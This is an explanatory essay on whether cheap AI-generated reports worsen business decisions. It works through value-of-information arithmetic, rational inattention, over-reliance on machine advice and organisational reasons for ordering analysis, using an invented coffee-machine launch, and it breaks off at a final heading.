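# Does cheap AI-generated analysis make decisions worse?

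## What is the worry about cheap analysis, and what makes a decision worse?

Generative AI can write business memos, forecasts, scenarios and research reports in minutes and for very little money. Organisations used to pay analysts for this work and wait days or weeks for it. The time that managers, officials and doctors have to read has not grown to match. Some writers on management and economics think the extra analysis will make decisions slower or worse, while others expect it mostly to help. The dispute draws on decision theory, the economics of information and decades of experiments in which people take advice from machines.

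Suppose a product manager has to decide by noon whether to launch a new coffee machine this autumn. At eleven she has five reports that her colleagues produced overnight with AI systems: a demand forecast, a review of competitors, a pricing study, a list of risks and a set of scenarios. Each is twenty pages long and reads well. Three end with a recommendation to launch and two with a recommendation to wait. She has time to read perhaps one of them properly, but not to trace its figures to their sources. A few years ago she would have had a single report, from an analyst whose weaknesses she knew.

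Some executives say they have too much analysis, but the evidence that this is a problem is thin so far. *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, 2026) relays second-hand anecdotes from executives who spoke to the consultant Amy Webb. One described "insta-decks", presentations that once took a week to build and now take a day, so the same team receives five times as many. Another said that too much analysis had left their staff in something like decision paralysis. An undated opinion post, *How the AI content deluge will make decisions harder*, predicts fatigue and errors among managers, but concedes that nobody has yet publicly admitted to a bad decision caused by an AI-written report. Deloitte cites a 2023 survey by Oracle, a software vendor, in which 72% of business leaders said that the volume of data and their lack of trust in it had stopped them from making any decision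 at all. That question combined two causes and concerned data in general, so it is weak evidence about AI-generated analysis.

### Four versions of the claim

The complaint that cheap analysis makes decisions worse can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

Analysis can replace action. Korn Ferry's *The Human+AI Equation* describes an executive team that meets to choose an AI pilot project, leaves energised but without having chosen one, and is no closer to committing when it meets again two months later. The story is a consultancy's illustration, but it is plausible that every new option or scenario gives people a respectable reason to wait.

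It can also mean that there is more to read than people can process, which psychologists call information overload. The economists Fahn and Li point out that length and polish used to be rough signs of effort. Now anyone can produce a fluent memo, and it's unclear whether the memo is true or relevant until somebody spends time checking it. They call this extra work an "evaluation tax". The extreme case is workslop, AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task.

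Another version of the worry is that people defer to wrong advice. The manager might skim the five summaries and go with the majority, three to two. That majority may be weaker evidence than it looks if the same model, or similar ones, wrote all five reports. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, cites an experiment by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

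The slowest harm people worry about is losing the ability to judge, which may not show in the decisions they make today. Fourie argues in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that writing produces both the manuscript an author publishes now and the judgement the author will have next year. AI can improve the manuscript and weaken the judgement, depending on which part of the work the author hands over.

Each version of the worry needs its own evidence. Deference even makes paralysis less likely, since a manager who accepts whatever the AI recommends will decide quickly. The obvious way to help a manager who can't decide is to give her a one-page AI summary with a single firm recommendation, but that also encourages her to defer.

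### The parts of a decision

To see where cheap analysis could help or harm, it is useful to take the launch decision apart.

| Part | In the launch case | What AI has done to its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Profit this year, or customers for later years? | Little: a system can list aims, but someone has to hold them |
| Options | Launch, wait, or try one city first | Much cheaper |
| Prediction | How likely is strong demand? | Much cheaper, with varying accuracy |
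| Judgement | How bad would failure be, and do the grounds justify the risk? | Disputed |
| Commitment | Signing the factory order | Little |
| Follow-through | Keeping staff and money on the plan | Cheaper where software can do the step, otherwise little |

Commitment has its own row because wanting to do something is not yet a decision. Ronald Howard and Ali Abbas, quoted in *Decision quality* on Kris Yotam's wiki, illustrate this with a person who claims to have decided to diet. They say a decision involves an irrevocable allocation of resources. Commitment also depends on other people. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models a strategist, human or machine, who must generate confidence and agreement as well as find the right course. Gans presumes that AI has trouble being credible on questions that depend on judgement.

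The distinction between prediction and judgement comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. In their model, a person picks an action *x* whose payoff *u*(*x*, θ) depends on an uncertain state of the world θ, here strong or weak demand. A prediction is a signal that improves the person's estimate of how likely each state is. Judgement is working out *u*, the payoff of each action in each state. They assume that judgement takes time and effort and that only people can do it.

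Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose all five reports estimate a 70% chance of strong demand. A launch earns 4 million if demand is strong and loses 3 million if it is weak, and waiting earns nothing. The expected gain from launching is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 million, so she should launch. But suppose the firm would also lose its bank credit if the launch failed, so she counts a failed launch as a loss of 12 million. The expected gain is then 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8 million, and she should wait. The prediction is the same in both cases, and a sixth report that also estimated 70% would not help her decide which loss figure to use.

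Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are generally complements, provided that judgement isn't too difficult. The more situations a machine can identify in advance, the more worthwhile it is to work out what to do in each. Cheaper prediction therefore raises the demand for judgement, but the cost of judgement does not fall in their model.

That last assumption is now in dispute. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) contends that AI also makes competent-looking judgement almost effortless to produce, and that verification, legitimacy and authentic provenance are now scarce instead. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) is more critical, arguing that a model that drafts a peer review is predicting what a competent judge would conclude, so AI has made it easy to produce counterfeit judgement. Hill avoids part of the dispute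 by separating evaluation (scoring or ranking something against a criterion) from judgement (settling which grounds matter) and from authorisation (settling whether those grounds suffice to commit resources). AI can make one of these easier without making the others easier. This distinction seems the most useful way to describe the problem. An AI system can rank the five reports in seconds on any criterion the manager names, and can propose a figure for the lost bank credit, but she still has to choose the criterion and answer for the figure.

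Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since revised their scheme. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025) splits judgement into opportunity judgement, the ability to spot something worth improving, and payoff judgement, the ability to know which action suits a given state, and treats generative AI as supplying some of both. In this model, a worker with a better tool puts in less effort. The tool raises the chance of success and the reduced effort lowers it, so the net effect can go either way. Under one simple set of assumptions (success rises with the square root of effort and tool quality, and each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome), the two effects cancel exactly. The worker is better off because they put in less effort, but the work is no better than before. This is a special case, but it shows how good tools can fail to improve decisions even when everyone behaves rationally.

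### Good decisions that end badly

Decision quality means how well a choice serves the decision-maker's aims, given what she could have known at the time. On the first set of figures above, launching is a good decision even though it loses 3 million three times in ten. A bad decision can also turn out well. ChangeThis' *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (2024) gives the example of a drunk driver who gets home without an accident. The result of a single launch is therefore weak evidence about the person who ordered it, but Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* holds that consistently better decisions bring better outcomes on average.

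People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with how each turned out. The students knew they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the result was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated their first experiment, which had only 20 participants, with 692 people online and again found the bias.

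Decisions are also hard to judge by their outcomes in practice. *What's a Good Decision* (2016) observes that results may take years to appear, and that nobody sees what the rejected option would have brought. Decision analysts therefore look at how people made the choice. *The Requirements for Decision Quality* lists an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, relevant and reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. This is a practitioners' checklist, not an experimental finding. Of the items on it, a report adds directly to the information, and perhaps to the alternatives and the reasoning, but does much less for values and commitment.

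### What studies measure, and against what

Accuracy, the share of decisions that match a known right answer, is the obvious thing to measure in an experiment, but it treats all errors alike. Two managers can each get eight out of ten launch decisions right, even if one's mistakes were shelving two products that would have sold modestly and the other's were launching two disasters. Real launch decisions also seldom have a known right answer.

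A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But if two in three product launches succeed, a forecaster who gives every launch a 67% chance is well calibrated, and her forecasts don't help anyone choose between products.

Expected loss improves on accuracy by weighting each kind of error by how bad it is, so the answer depends on the weights. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) presents a method for testing different weights for a false alarm relative to a missed case. It shows which weights favour the person with AI advice, which favour the person alone, and which leave the data inconclusive. Someone still has to use judgement to choose the weight.

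Speed is easy to record but doesn't show whether the quick answer was right. Follow-through, meaning whether people did what they had decided to do, is the measure most directly relevant to the fear that analysis replaces action, but a team can follow through on a bad plan.

Each of these measures needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI across many tasks and models. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The same team's earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with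 older, non-generative systems. The same evidence can therefore support both the claim that AI improves decisions and the claim that human involvement makes them worse.

Results varied widely between the experiments behind both averages. Vaccaro and colleagues also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures, with only small human audits. They caution that putting speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make gains in them equivalent in practice.

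Neither baseline quite fits the worry about cheap analysis. To test that worry in the coffee-machine case, we would need to compare the same manager with one report and with five. Comparing people with and without AI shows whether the help was worth having at all, but not at what point more of it stopped helping.

### Following advice and ignoring it

Decision support is any tool that gives a person information, predictions or recommendations and leaves the choice to them. All five reports fit this definition. People can make two opposite mistakes with decision support. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act without it, despite other available evidence that doing so is a mistake. For example, the manager orders stock based on the forecast even though her main retailer told her yesterday that it is closing. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even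 though it is better than one's own judgement. For example, she drops a forecasting tool after one bad miss, although it has been more accurate than her guesses for two years.

Appropriate reliance lies between them. Researchers usually define it as following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In this example, that means she accepts the sound demand forecast and rejects the pricing study that left out tax.

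In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to fix a flaw in that definition. The definition judges reliance by whether the advice proved correct, which people can't know beforehand. Someone who follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will count as over-relying whenever the adviser is wrong. The definition also produces contradictions. When a person with AI does worse than the AI alone, it looks as though the person should have trusted the AI more, yet in several such experiments most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice.

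Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. They divide the shortfall in payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. Telling people how accurate the machine is may correct their general level of trust, but someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones needs a different kind of help.

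### The case for more analysis

The opposing view is that most bad decisions have come from too little analysis. When analysis is expensive, a shopkeeper sets prices by habit, a tenant signs a lease that no lawyer has read, and a small charity repeats last year's programme because nobody has time to find out whether it worked. Large companies and rich people could always buy advice. On this view, executives overloaded with analysis are rare, and better off than the many people who have too little.

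Theory gives some support to the view that cheap analysis can improve decisions. In the 2019 model of Agrawal and colleagues, a decision-maker without predictions must make the same choice whatever the circumstances, and in a complicated world that is usually a safe default. The evidence on who gains also supports this view. In a survey of workplace studies, Agrawal and colleagues note that AI often narrows the gap between stronger and weaker workers within the firms that adopt it, although in their model the gap can also widen again as tools improve. Fourie expects easier drafting to help researchers who write in a second language most, since their trouble with English has nothing to do with the quality of their evidence.

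*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows more generally that access to AI cannot worsen the choices of a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows how reliable each source is and how much the sources overlap. Such a manager could always ignore the five reports. Any harm must therefore come from how real people combine what they are told.

The proof counts the gain from information but doesn't subtract the time it takes to read. If she spends an hour on the reports, she can't use that hour to telephone her retailers. She is free to read one report and stop, or to ask for none, provided that she can tell beforehand which one is worth reading and that her boss won't later ask why she ignored the other four.

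## When is one more analysis worth having?

An analysis is worth having if it might change what someone does and the expected gain from that change is more than the analysis costs. Decision theorists call this expected gain the value of information. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* sets out the idea using the example of a construction firm working out how much it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid before bidding for a contract.

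In the notation used earlier, where *u*(*x*, θ) is the payoff of action *x* when the state of the world is θ, and writing *s* for what a report finds, the formula is:

Value of information = E<sub>*s*</sub>[ max<sub>*x*</sub> E[*u*(*x*, θ) | *s*] ] − max<sub>*x*</sub> E[*u*(*x*, θ)]

The last term is the expected payoff of the best action the manager could take now. To get the term before it, she works out the expected payoff of her best action for each finding the report might contain, then averages those payoffs, weighting each by how likely the finding is.

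Suppose the coffee-machine launch is small. It earns 100 if demand is strong and loses 80 if demand is weak, and the two are equally likely. Waiting earns nothing. (All the figures for this launch are invented, and money is in thousands.) Launching without a report earns 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10 on average. Now suppose she can get a report that is right 80% of the time, whether demand is strong or weak. Half the time the report will be favourable. The chance of strong demand is then 80%, so launching earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 80 = 64 on average. The other half of the time the report will be unfavourable, and she waits, because launching would lose 44 on average. With the report she earns 0.5 × 64 = 32 on average, which is 22 more than without it.

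All of that gain comes from the launches she calls off. If she would launch whatever the report contained, even an accurate report would be worth nothing. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, gives zero as the lower limit on the value of information and the value of perfect information as the upper limit. A manager who knew demand for certain would launch only in strong markets and make 50 on average, which is 40 more than launching without a report. If each report costs 8 to read and check, five cost 40, so they can't leave her better off, however good they are.

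### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal decider

The value of information is never negative in Howard's formula, because the manager can always ignore the report. The statistician David Blackwell generalized this idea in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), where he called one source of information more informative than another if a person could do at least as well with it in every decision problem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one source is more informative than another exactly when someone could produce the second from the first by adding random noise, which statisticians call garbling.

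For example, if a report is right 80% of the time and its finding is reversed at random one time in three, it will be right only 60% of the time. A manager with the 80% report could do this herself by rolling a die, so she can't be worse off than a manager with only the 60% report. Nobody can turn the 60% report back into the 80% one. In the launch example, the 60% report adds only 4. Having no report is the extreme case of garbling, so a free report can't hurt someone who uses it perfectly. The earlier result that access to AI cannot worsen a perfectly rational person's choices follows from the same reasoning.

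Blackwell's ranking leaves many pairs of reports unranked. Suppose a cautious report flags every weak market but also 40% of strong ones, while an optimistic report approves every strong market but also 40% of weak ones. Both are right 80% of the time. In the launch example, the cautious report adds 20 and the optimistic one adds 24. If a failed launch lost 200 instead of 80, the cautious report would add 30 and the optimistic one only 10. A single accuracy figure from a vendor therefore isn't enough to tell which report is worth more. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two possible states, the two error rates are enough to describe the comparison. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022) ask how to compare the value of the information that different machine-learning prediction algorithms supply.

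The theorem is correct, but it describes someone who pays nothing to read, weighs evidence perfectly and loses nothing by waiting.

People misweigh evidence, and this can make even free reports harmful. Suppose the manager gets three versions of the same favourable report. The chance of strong demand is still 80%, but if she treats the reports as independent she will put it at 98%. She might then choose a national launch, which earns 150 if demand is strong and loses 400 if it is weak, because at 98% it looks much better than the ordinary launch. At the true 80% it is worth 0.8 × 150 − 0.2 × 400 = 40, against 64 for the ordinary launch. One report improved her decision by 22, but three copies improve it by only 10, even ignoring the time spent reading them.

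Waiting for a report can also cancel the gain from having it. Suppose a rival enters the market while she waits, and the payoff from a strong launch falls from 100 to 65. Deciding with the report is then worth 18, only 8 more than launching today without it. Reading the report also costs 8, so she gains nothing by waiting.

Blackwell's result also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the manager knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) proves that when several people respond to one another, more information can in general leave a player worse off, unless one restricts in advance how the game may change. For instance, a supplier who hears that the manager has a favourable forecast might hold out for a higher price.

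### Attention as the scarce resource

For cheap analysis, the failed assumption that matters most is that reading takes no time or attention. Economists were writing about this problem long before AI could draft a memo. The classic statement is Simon's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), whose main passages are reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Simon observed that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as a growing population of rabbits consumes lettuce, so most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions.

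Simon concluded from this that organisations should be designed by a simple rule, which is that a computer or a new department reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. By that test, a system that turns one question into five twenty-page reports adds to the manager's load, while one that condenses five reports into one reliable page reduces it, provided she doesn't still have to read all five.

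Christopher Sims developed a mathematical theory of limited attention called rational inattention. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) treats a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, so what the person does can depend on the world only through the information that gets through. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) distinguishes the resources needed to deliver information from those needed to process it mentally, and both from those needed to investigate something nobody yet knows. The head of a drug company might approve a clinical trial, test two packages on a focus group, or step outside to see if it's raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand in each case, each settles one yes-or-no question and so provides the same amount of information, but the three take very different amounts of money and effort. Cheap AI-generated reports mostly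 reduce the work of gathering and writing up what is already available. They can do this without making a market trial less expensive or giving the reader more time.

In the standard model, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, the manager decides what to pay attention to as well as what to do. She maximises:

E[*u*(*x*, θ)] − λ*I*(*x*; θ)

Here *I*, the mutual information, measures how closely her action tracks the state of the market, and λ is the effort each unit of attention takes. She never spends effort distinguishing between two findings that would lead to the same action. She attends more closely when the stakes are higher, and if attention takes enough effort, she may consider only one course of action.

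In the model, she also chooses which mistakes to make. In the launch example, if λ is 50 (about 35 for each yes-or-no question settled), she does best to launch in 90% of strong markets and 20% of weak ones. She accepts more mistaken launches than missed ones because she loses 100 from a missed launch and 80 from a mistaken one.

Rational inattention doesn't by itself predict that extra reports will make decisions worse, since a rational manager with too little time would leave most of them unread.

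### One report or five

Suppose she does have to read and check every report she receives, at a cost of 8 each, which covers her time, her staff's time and the other work they put off. Each report is right 80% of the time, and the reports' errors are independent.

| Reports | Value added before reading costs | Added by the last report | Cost of reading and checking | Net gain over launching blind |
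|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 8 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 1.6 | 16 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 7.0 | 24 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 31.4 | 0.8 | 32 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 34.8 | 3.4 | 40 | −5.2 |

She does best with one report. With four she is slightly worse off than if she had launched without any reports, and with five she is clearly worse off. Her choice keeps getting better with more reports, so someone who measured only the quality of the choice would conclude that five reports are best.

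The second report adds so little because, on its own, it rarely changes what she does. If the first was favourable and the second is unfavourable, they cancel out, leaving her at even odds, and she launches anyway. The second report matters only when the first was unfavourable and the second is favourable, which happens 16% of the time. She then launches instead of waiting and gains 10 on average, so the second report adds an average of 0.16 × 10 = 1.6.

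The third report adds more because it can break a tie. The first two disagree 32% of the time, which leaves her at her starting odds, where one report is worth 22, so the third adds 0.32 × 22, or about 7. The fourth can only produce another tie, so it adds less than 1. This up-and-down pattern depends on the reports being equally accurate and the odds starting even. Even without those conditions, a report that doesn't change the manager's choice adds nothing to the decision, even if it makes her feel surer.

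### Who pays for writing and who pays for reading

So far the reports have cost nothing to write. Suppose instead that an analyst charges 15 for each one. The first report now costs 23 in all and adds only 22, so the manager should launch blind. If AI cuts the cost of writing to zero, the same report gives a net gain of 14. Some decisions that people used to be right to make blind now justify a report, which supports the argument that most people have had too little analysis.

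Free writing can leave an organisation worse off when the person who orders the reports doesn't have to read them. Suppose a colleague cares about the launch and pays for the writing, but gives no thought to the manager's time. When writing costs 15, he orders one report, because it is worth 22 and further reports would add far less than they cost. Once the manager's reading time is counted, the organisation loses 1. When writing costs nothing, every extra report seems to him to help a little, so he has no reason to stop. If he sends five, the organisation loses 5.2, although it could have gained 14 if he had stopped at one. The manager's reading time is what economists call an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on someone else. The loss doesn't depend on anyone having a bad motive, such as wanting reports as an excuse for a delay.

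Independence matters as much as price. If three reports share the same errors, together they add 22, the same as one report, but cost 24 to read. The manager loses 2 even if she knows they are copies. Partial overlap gives results in between. If there is an even chance that the three are copies, they add about 26.3 on average, for a net gain of 2.3, far below the 14 from reading just one. Blackwell proved that replacing a report with a more informative one improves the whole collection, but his proof assumes independent sources. Reports from similar AI systems may not be independent, since AI evaluators' errors have overlapped in at least some tests.

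### Reports that can be ignored or summarised

The losses in the table depend on the manager having to read every report. If she can ignore reports without penalty, she can read just one of the five and keep the gain of 14, so the extra reports do her no harm.

But this works only if she can pick a good report without reading them all. Suppose one of the five is right 80% of the time, the other four are no better than a coin toss, and she can tell which is which only by reading and checking them. On average she will have to check three to find the good one. That costs 24 and the information is worth 22, so she does better to launch without reading any. If a trusted colleague marked the good report, she would need to read only that one and would gain 14. The four worthless reports make the good one not worth looking for, even though the manager makes no mistake.

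Ignoring information may not come easily either. Simon thought people had inherited their attitudes to information from a time when books were scarce, and that these attitudes were badly suited to an age of photocopiers. Most people, for example, couldn't bring themselves to throw away a bound volume.

A reliable summary would help much more than permission to ignore things. Suppose she again has five independent reports, each right 80% of the time, and a one-page summary gives the correct number of favourable ones. If reading and checking the page takes 8 off the full gain of 34.8, she keeps 26.8, nearly twice what she gets from reading one report. This is the best case for AI in the example, because it uses cheap analysis to save attention.

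The summary's advantage depends on its being reliable. If it reverses the majority finding one time in five, its net value falls to 10.9, and she would do better to read a single report properly. Such a summary is a garbling in Blackwell's sense. If she has to open all five reports to check the summary, she does all the reading it was meant to save, and the summary adds to her work.

### When to stop

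A manager who reads reports one at a time can decide after each one whether to go on. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, credits Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) with the general theory of learning from information that arrives in sequence. At each point the manager compares the best action she could take now with every plan for further analysis that she could afford. A plan is worth following if:

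expected gain from changing the choice > cost of the analysis + cost of the delay

She should stop when she expects no further analysis within her budget to change her choice by enough to justify its cost and delay.

Suppose her first report is favourable, so launching is worth 64. One more report can't change her mind, because even an unfavourable one would only bring her back to even odds, and she would still launch. Two more would change her mind if both were unfavourable, which has a 16% chance. She would then avoid an expected loss of 44, so the plan is worth about 7. Following it would cost at least 8, so she should launch now.

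If the first report is unfavourable, there is a 32% chance that a second would be favourable and bring her back to even odds, where launching is worth 10. That makes the second report worth 3.2, less than its cost of 8. She could also plan to read a third report if the second is favourable. Reading one more report from even odds is worth 32 − 8 = 24, so the second report would then be worth 0.32 × 24 = 7.7. That is still just short of 8, so she should stop and wait.

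That last calculation is close, and lowering the cost slightly shows why the test has to cover whole plans. If each report cost 7 instead of 8, the second report would still not be worth reading on its own. But the plan of reading a third if the second is favourable would be worth 0.32 × 25 = 8, more than 7, so she should carry on. Someone who only ever considered the value of the next report would stop too soon.

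The further analysis could be a trial instead of another report. Suppose that, before reading anything, she could try the machine in one city, and that the trial would be right 95% of the time and cost 20, including the delay. It would add 35.5, for a net gain of 15.5, slightly more than the 14 from a free report. Free reports can distract from an option like this because only the trial has a visible price.

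In practice, nobody knows that a report is right exactly 80% of the time or costs exactly 8 to read. The manager can still ask what finding would change her decision, how likely she is to see it, and how much better off she would be. If she can't name such a finding, another report is unlikely to be worth her time.

The rule doesn't supply the payoffs, though, so she has to judge how bad a failed launch would be before she can tell whether to read the report. If failure would cost her 400 or more, even a favourable report wouldn't justify launching, because 0.8 × 100 is no more than 0.2 × 400. The report would then be worth nothing instead of 22.

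## Why might people commission analysis instead of deciding?

People in organisations often keep ordering reports even when no report they could afford would change their minds. A manager who wanted only to make the best choice would stop at that point. Researchers noticed this behaviour decades before AI systems could write reports, and one of their main explanations is that a report can be useful to the person who asks for it even when it doesn't improve the decision.

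### Managers who already had too much

In the 1960s, companies were buying their first computerised information systems, whose designers assumed that managers were short of information. Ackoff (1967) argued in *Management Misinformation Systems* that most managers suffered more from an excess of irrelevant information than from a shortage. He estimated that he received 43 hours' worth of unsolicited reading in an average week. He also saw a stock report of about 600 pages that circulated among managers every day. He wanted designers to put less effort into storing and retrieving data and more into filtering and condensing it.

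Ackoff and a few colleagues tested how far a text can be cut before readers learn less from it. They took eight articles on operations research (the use of mathematics to plan business operations), four that a panel of experts had rated above average and four below. Writers cut each article to two-thirds and to one-third of its length, only by deleting words, and also wrote an abstract. Graduate students then read one version and took an exam that the article's author had written. With the above-average articles, students who read a third of the text did as well as those who read all of it, and only those who read just the abstract did worse. With the below-average articles, students who read just the abstract did best. Only two students read each version of each article, so the result is only suggestive, and Ackoff himself thought the sample too small for general conclusions.

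Managers also ask for too much information. Ackoff's explanation was that someone who doesn't understand what drives a result can't tell which facts matter, so she asks for everything to be safe. At one oil company, marketing managers named almost seventy variables they thought affected sales at a new service station. The company's researchers added about half that number and built a forecasting equation from the thirty-five or so that were statistically significant. Another team then predicted sales better using just one of the variables, traffic flow.

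Ackoff drew mostly on his own experience as a consultant, so it's hard to say how typical these companies were. He also treats the demand for information as an honest mistake that a better understanding of the business would correct.

### Information as a signal

In *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, Feldman and March (1981) set out to explain why people ask for information and then ignore it, which honest mistakes can't explain. They describe people who request reports they never read, or who act before the information arrives (passages reproduced in Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, 2012).

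Some of the reasons are mundane. The department that gathers information is usually not the one that uses it, and may care more about volume than relevance. Organisations also collect a lot of information, such as sales against target, just to keep watch. Most of it matters only on the rare occasion when something goes wrong, but it can still be worth collecting for that reason.

Rivalry also gives people reasons to commission analysis. People who want a particular decision send the manager information that favours it, and their opponents do the same, so she can't take any of it at face value. Feldman and March argue that this contest increases the supply of information, most of it unreliable.

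People may commission analysis for its symbolic value. Colleagues can seldom tell whether a decision was good, but they can see whether the person who made it consulted evidence. A thick file therefore suggests competence, whether or not anyone used it. Cheap AI-written reports ought to weaken this signal, since a careless manager can now assemble as thick a file as a careful one. Managers may still need the reports, though, because a proposal with a single page attached looks negligent if every other proposal comes with five reports.

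*In Search of Rationality* (Langley, 1989) studied the use of formal analysis in three organisations and found four groups of purposes: to obtain information, to communicate, to direct and control others, and to serve as a symbol. One pricing study for the coffee machine could serve all four. The manager might learn something from it, use it to win over the finance director, assign it to a junior colleague so that he finally deals with the pricing problem, or use it to show the board that she takes pricing seriously. Langley concluded that analysis and social interaction are inseparable in organisations. She suggested that formal analysis matters more where people who don't quite trust one another share the power to decide. If so, an organisation may order many reports as much because its people lack trust in one another as because they lack information.

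### How a useless report becomes worth ordering

Avoiding blame is the easiest of these motives to quantify. In the small coffee-machine launch, the firm earns 100 in a strong market and loses 80 in a weak one. After one favourable report that is right 80% of the time, launching is worth 64 on average. By the stopping rule, a second report of the same quality is then worth nothing to the firm, which should launch whatever the second result.

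The manager has her own stake in the result. Suppose a successful launch is worth 20 to her in bonus and reputation, and a failed one is worth −50. Waiting is worth 0, because nobody will see the sales the firm missed. An unfavourable second report would bring the odds of success back to even. A launch would then be worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15 to her, so she would wait.

| | Launch now, on one report | Order a second report, and launch only if it is also favourable |
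|---|---|---|
| Worth to the manager, before her reading time | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6 | 0.64 × 20 − 0.04 × 50 = 10.8 |
| Worth to the firm, before reading costs | 64 | 0.64 × 100 − 0.04 × 80 = 60.8 |
| Worth to the firm, after paying 8 to read and check the second report | 64 | 52.8 |

The second report is worth 4.8 to the manager because it helps her avoid the launches most likely to get her into trouble. The firm loses 11.2, mostly from the reading cost and otherwise from launches she now calls off even though the firm would have gained from them on average.

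If an analyst's fee of 15 came out of her budget, she wouldn't order the second report, and the firm would be better off. But she will order it if an AI system writes it for free and she personally bears only 3 of the burden of reading it. In this example, the fee kept her from acting on a bad incentive, which remains when cheap AI removes the fee.

This result depends on the lopsided penalty. If her rewards and losses were in proportion to the firm's, her interests would match the firm's and she would launch after one report. But managers have some reason to expect a lopsided penalty, since people rate the thinking behind a decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Feldman and March, as Eight to Late summarises them, argue that decision-makers know others will judge them in hindsight, so they try to anticipate every outcome and gather more information than they can use. Two favourable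 reports would also give her something to point to if the launch failed anyway, a benefit the figures leave out.

People can also commission analysis to postpone a conflict. Suppose the sales director wants to launch a product and the finance director is afraid of losing the bank's credit. They disagree about how bad a failure would be, which another demand forecast can't resolve. But both can agree to order one, because each can hope it will help his side and neither has to give way today. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel distinguish uncertainty from equivocality, which roughly means that people disagree about what the question is. They conclude that a major problem for managers is lack of clarity, not lack of data.

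Information can even make such a conflict worse. Ackoff describes a department store that judged its buyers on how quickly stock turned over and its sellers on gross sales. The sellers requested optimistic quantities to avoid running out. The buyers could see the same demand curves, so they discounted the request and planned to buy less. When the sellers heard this, they changed their price, and the buyers cut their plans again. If the two departments had kept each other fully informed, Ackoff writes, the store would have ended up buying and selling nothing. Management forbade them to communicate. Ackoff admits that he is caricaturing the case, but the conflict came from the goals the store had set for the two departments, so sharing more data would not have fixed it.

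Commissioning analysis also looks like progress. People in a meeting can agree on a study, assign it to someone and set a date for the result. Deciding to wait a month may delay the choice just as long, but it sounds indecisive. This is probably the least deliberate of the three motives, because a team can leave a meeting pleased with its list of studies and not notice that it has put off the choice.

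### Waiting for an answer that shouldn't matter

People also delay decisions when they have no boss to impress or colleague to fight. *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (Bastardi and Shafir, 1998) describes experiments, mostly with students making hypothetical choices, in which people waited for facts that shouldn't have affected their decisions.

In one experiment, participants played a loan officer considering an applicant who looked sound apart from an unpaid debt. Some learned straight away that the debt was $5,000, and most of these turned the applicant down. Others learned that it was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could wait to find out which. Most chose to wait, and then learned that it was $5,000. They now knew what the first group knew, but they were much more likely to approve the loan.

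Anyone who would refuse a person owing $5,000 has no reason to wait to find out whether the debt is $5,000 or $25,000, because a larger debt could only strengthen the case for refusal. But people who waited seem to have given the answer more weight than it deserved, since a debt of $5,000 looks like good news after the possibility of $25,000.

Fast AI tools could reduce the delay from each pointless question, since an answer might take three minutes instead of three weeks. But the tendency to act on the answer doesn't obviously depend on a long wait. A manager who can ask forty questions before lunch has more chances to ask one that shouldn't matter and then act on the answer. This is a guess about how the result would carry over, since nobody in these experiments used AI.

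### What AI adds to the old motives

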